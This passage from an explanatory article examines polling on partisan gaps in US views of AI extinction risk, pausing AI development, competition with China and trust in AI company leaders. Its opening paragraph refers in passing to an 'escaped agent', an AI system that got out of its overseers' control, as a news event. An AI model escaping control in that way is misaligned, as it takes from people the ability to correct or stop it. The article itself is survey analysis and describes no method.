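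Neither escaped agents nor lost jobs can easily explain the political gap, because liberals and conservatives heard about the same events. An event can divide people only if they interpret it differently or some follow it more closely than others. A conservative might read about an escaped agent and conclude that America needs to master the technology before China does, while a liberal might conclude that nobody is in control.

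Staff at The Argument, the magazine that published Jain's poll, compare AI to abortion to show how opinion can move once a danger becomes real. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. If the comparison holds, a serious AI accident could change opinion more than further warnings would. But abortion already divided the parties, while extinction from AI had only begun to.

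### A wider gap over slowing down

In Politico's September 2026 poll of more than 2,000 adults, majorities of both Harris voters (70%) and Trump voters (60%) thought there was at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Of all respondents, 17% were almost certain that it could, and Harris and Trump voters were about equally likely to give that answer.

Harris and Trump voters disagreed somewhat more about what to do than about the danger. Landymore reports that 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters thought AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development. That 14-point gap was 4 points wider than the gap over the danger. Among Trump voters, 40% preferred to keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits, compared with 28% of Harris voters.

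Competition with China may explain part of this. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that many respondents, particularly Trump voters, wanted to stay ahead of other countries. 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind. Republican leaders had been stressing the race with China since early 2025. Their supporters could accept that message and still believe AI was dangerous, just as Trump voters in Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment gave weight to both their leader's position and an argument against it.

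People could also believe the warnings without trusting those who gave them. In a poll for Politico, only 26% said AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, but in a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some respondents may have found the warnings more credible because they went against the companies' interest in selling AI. Others may already have thought AI was dangerous and would have agreed with anyone who said so.
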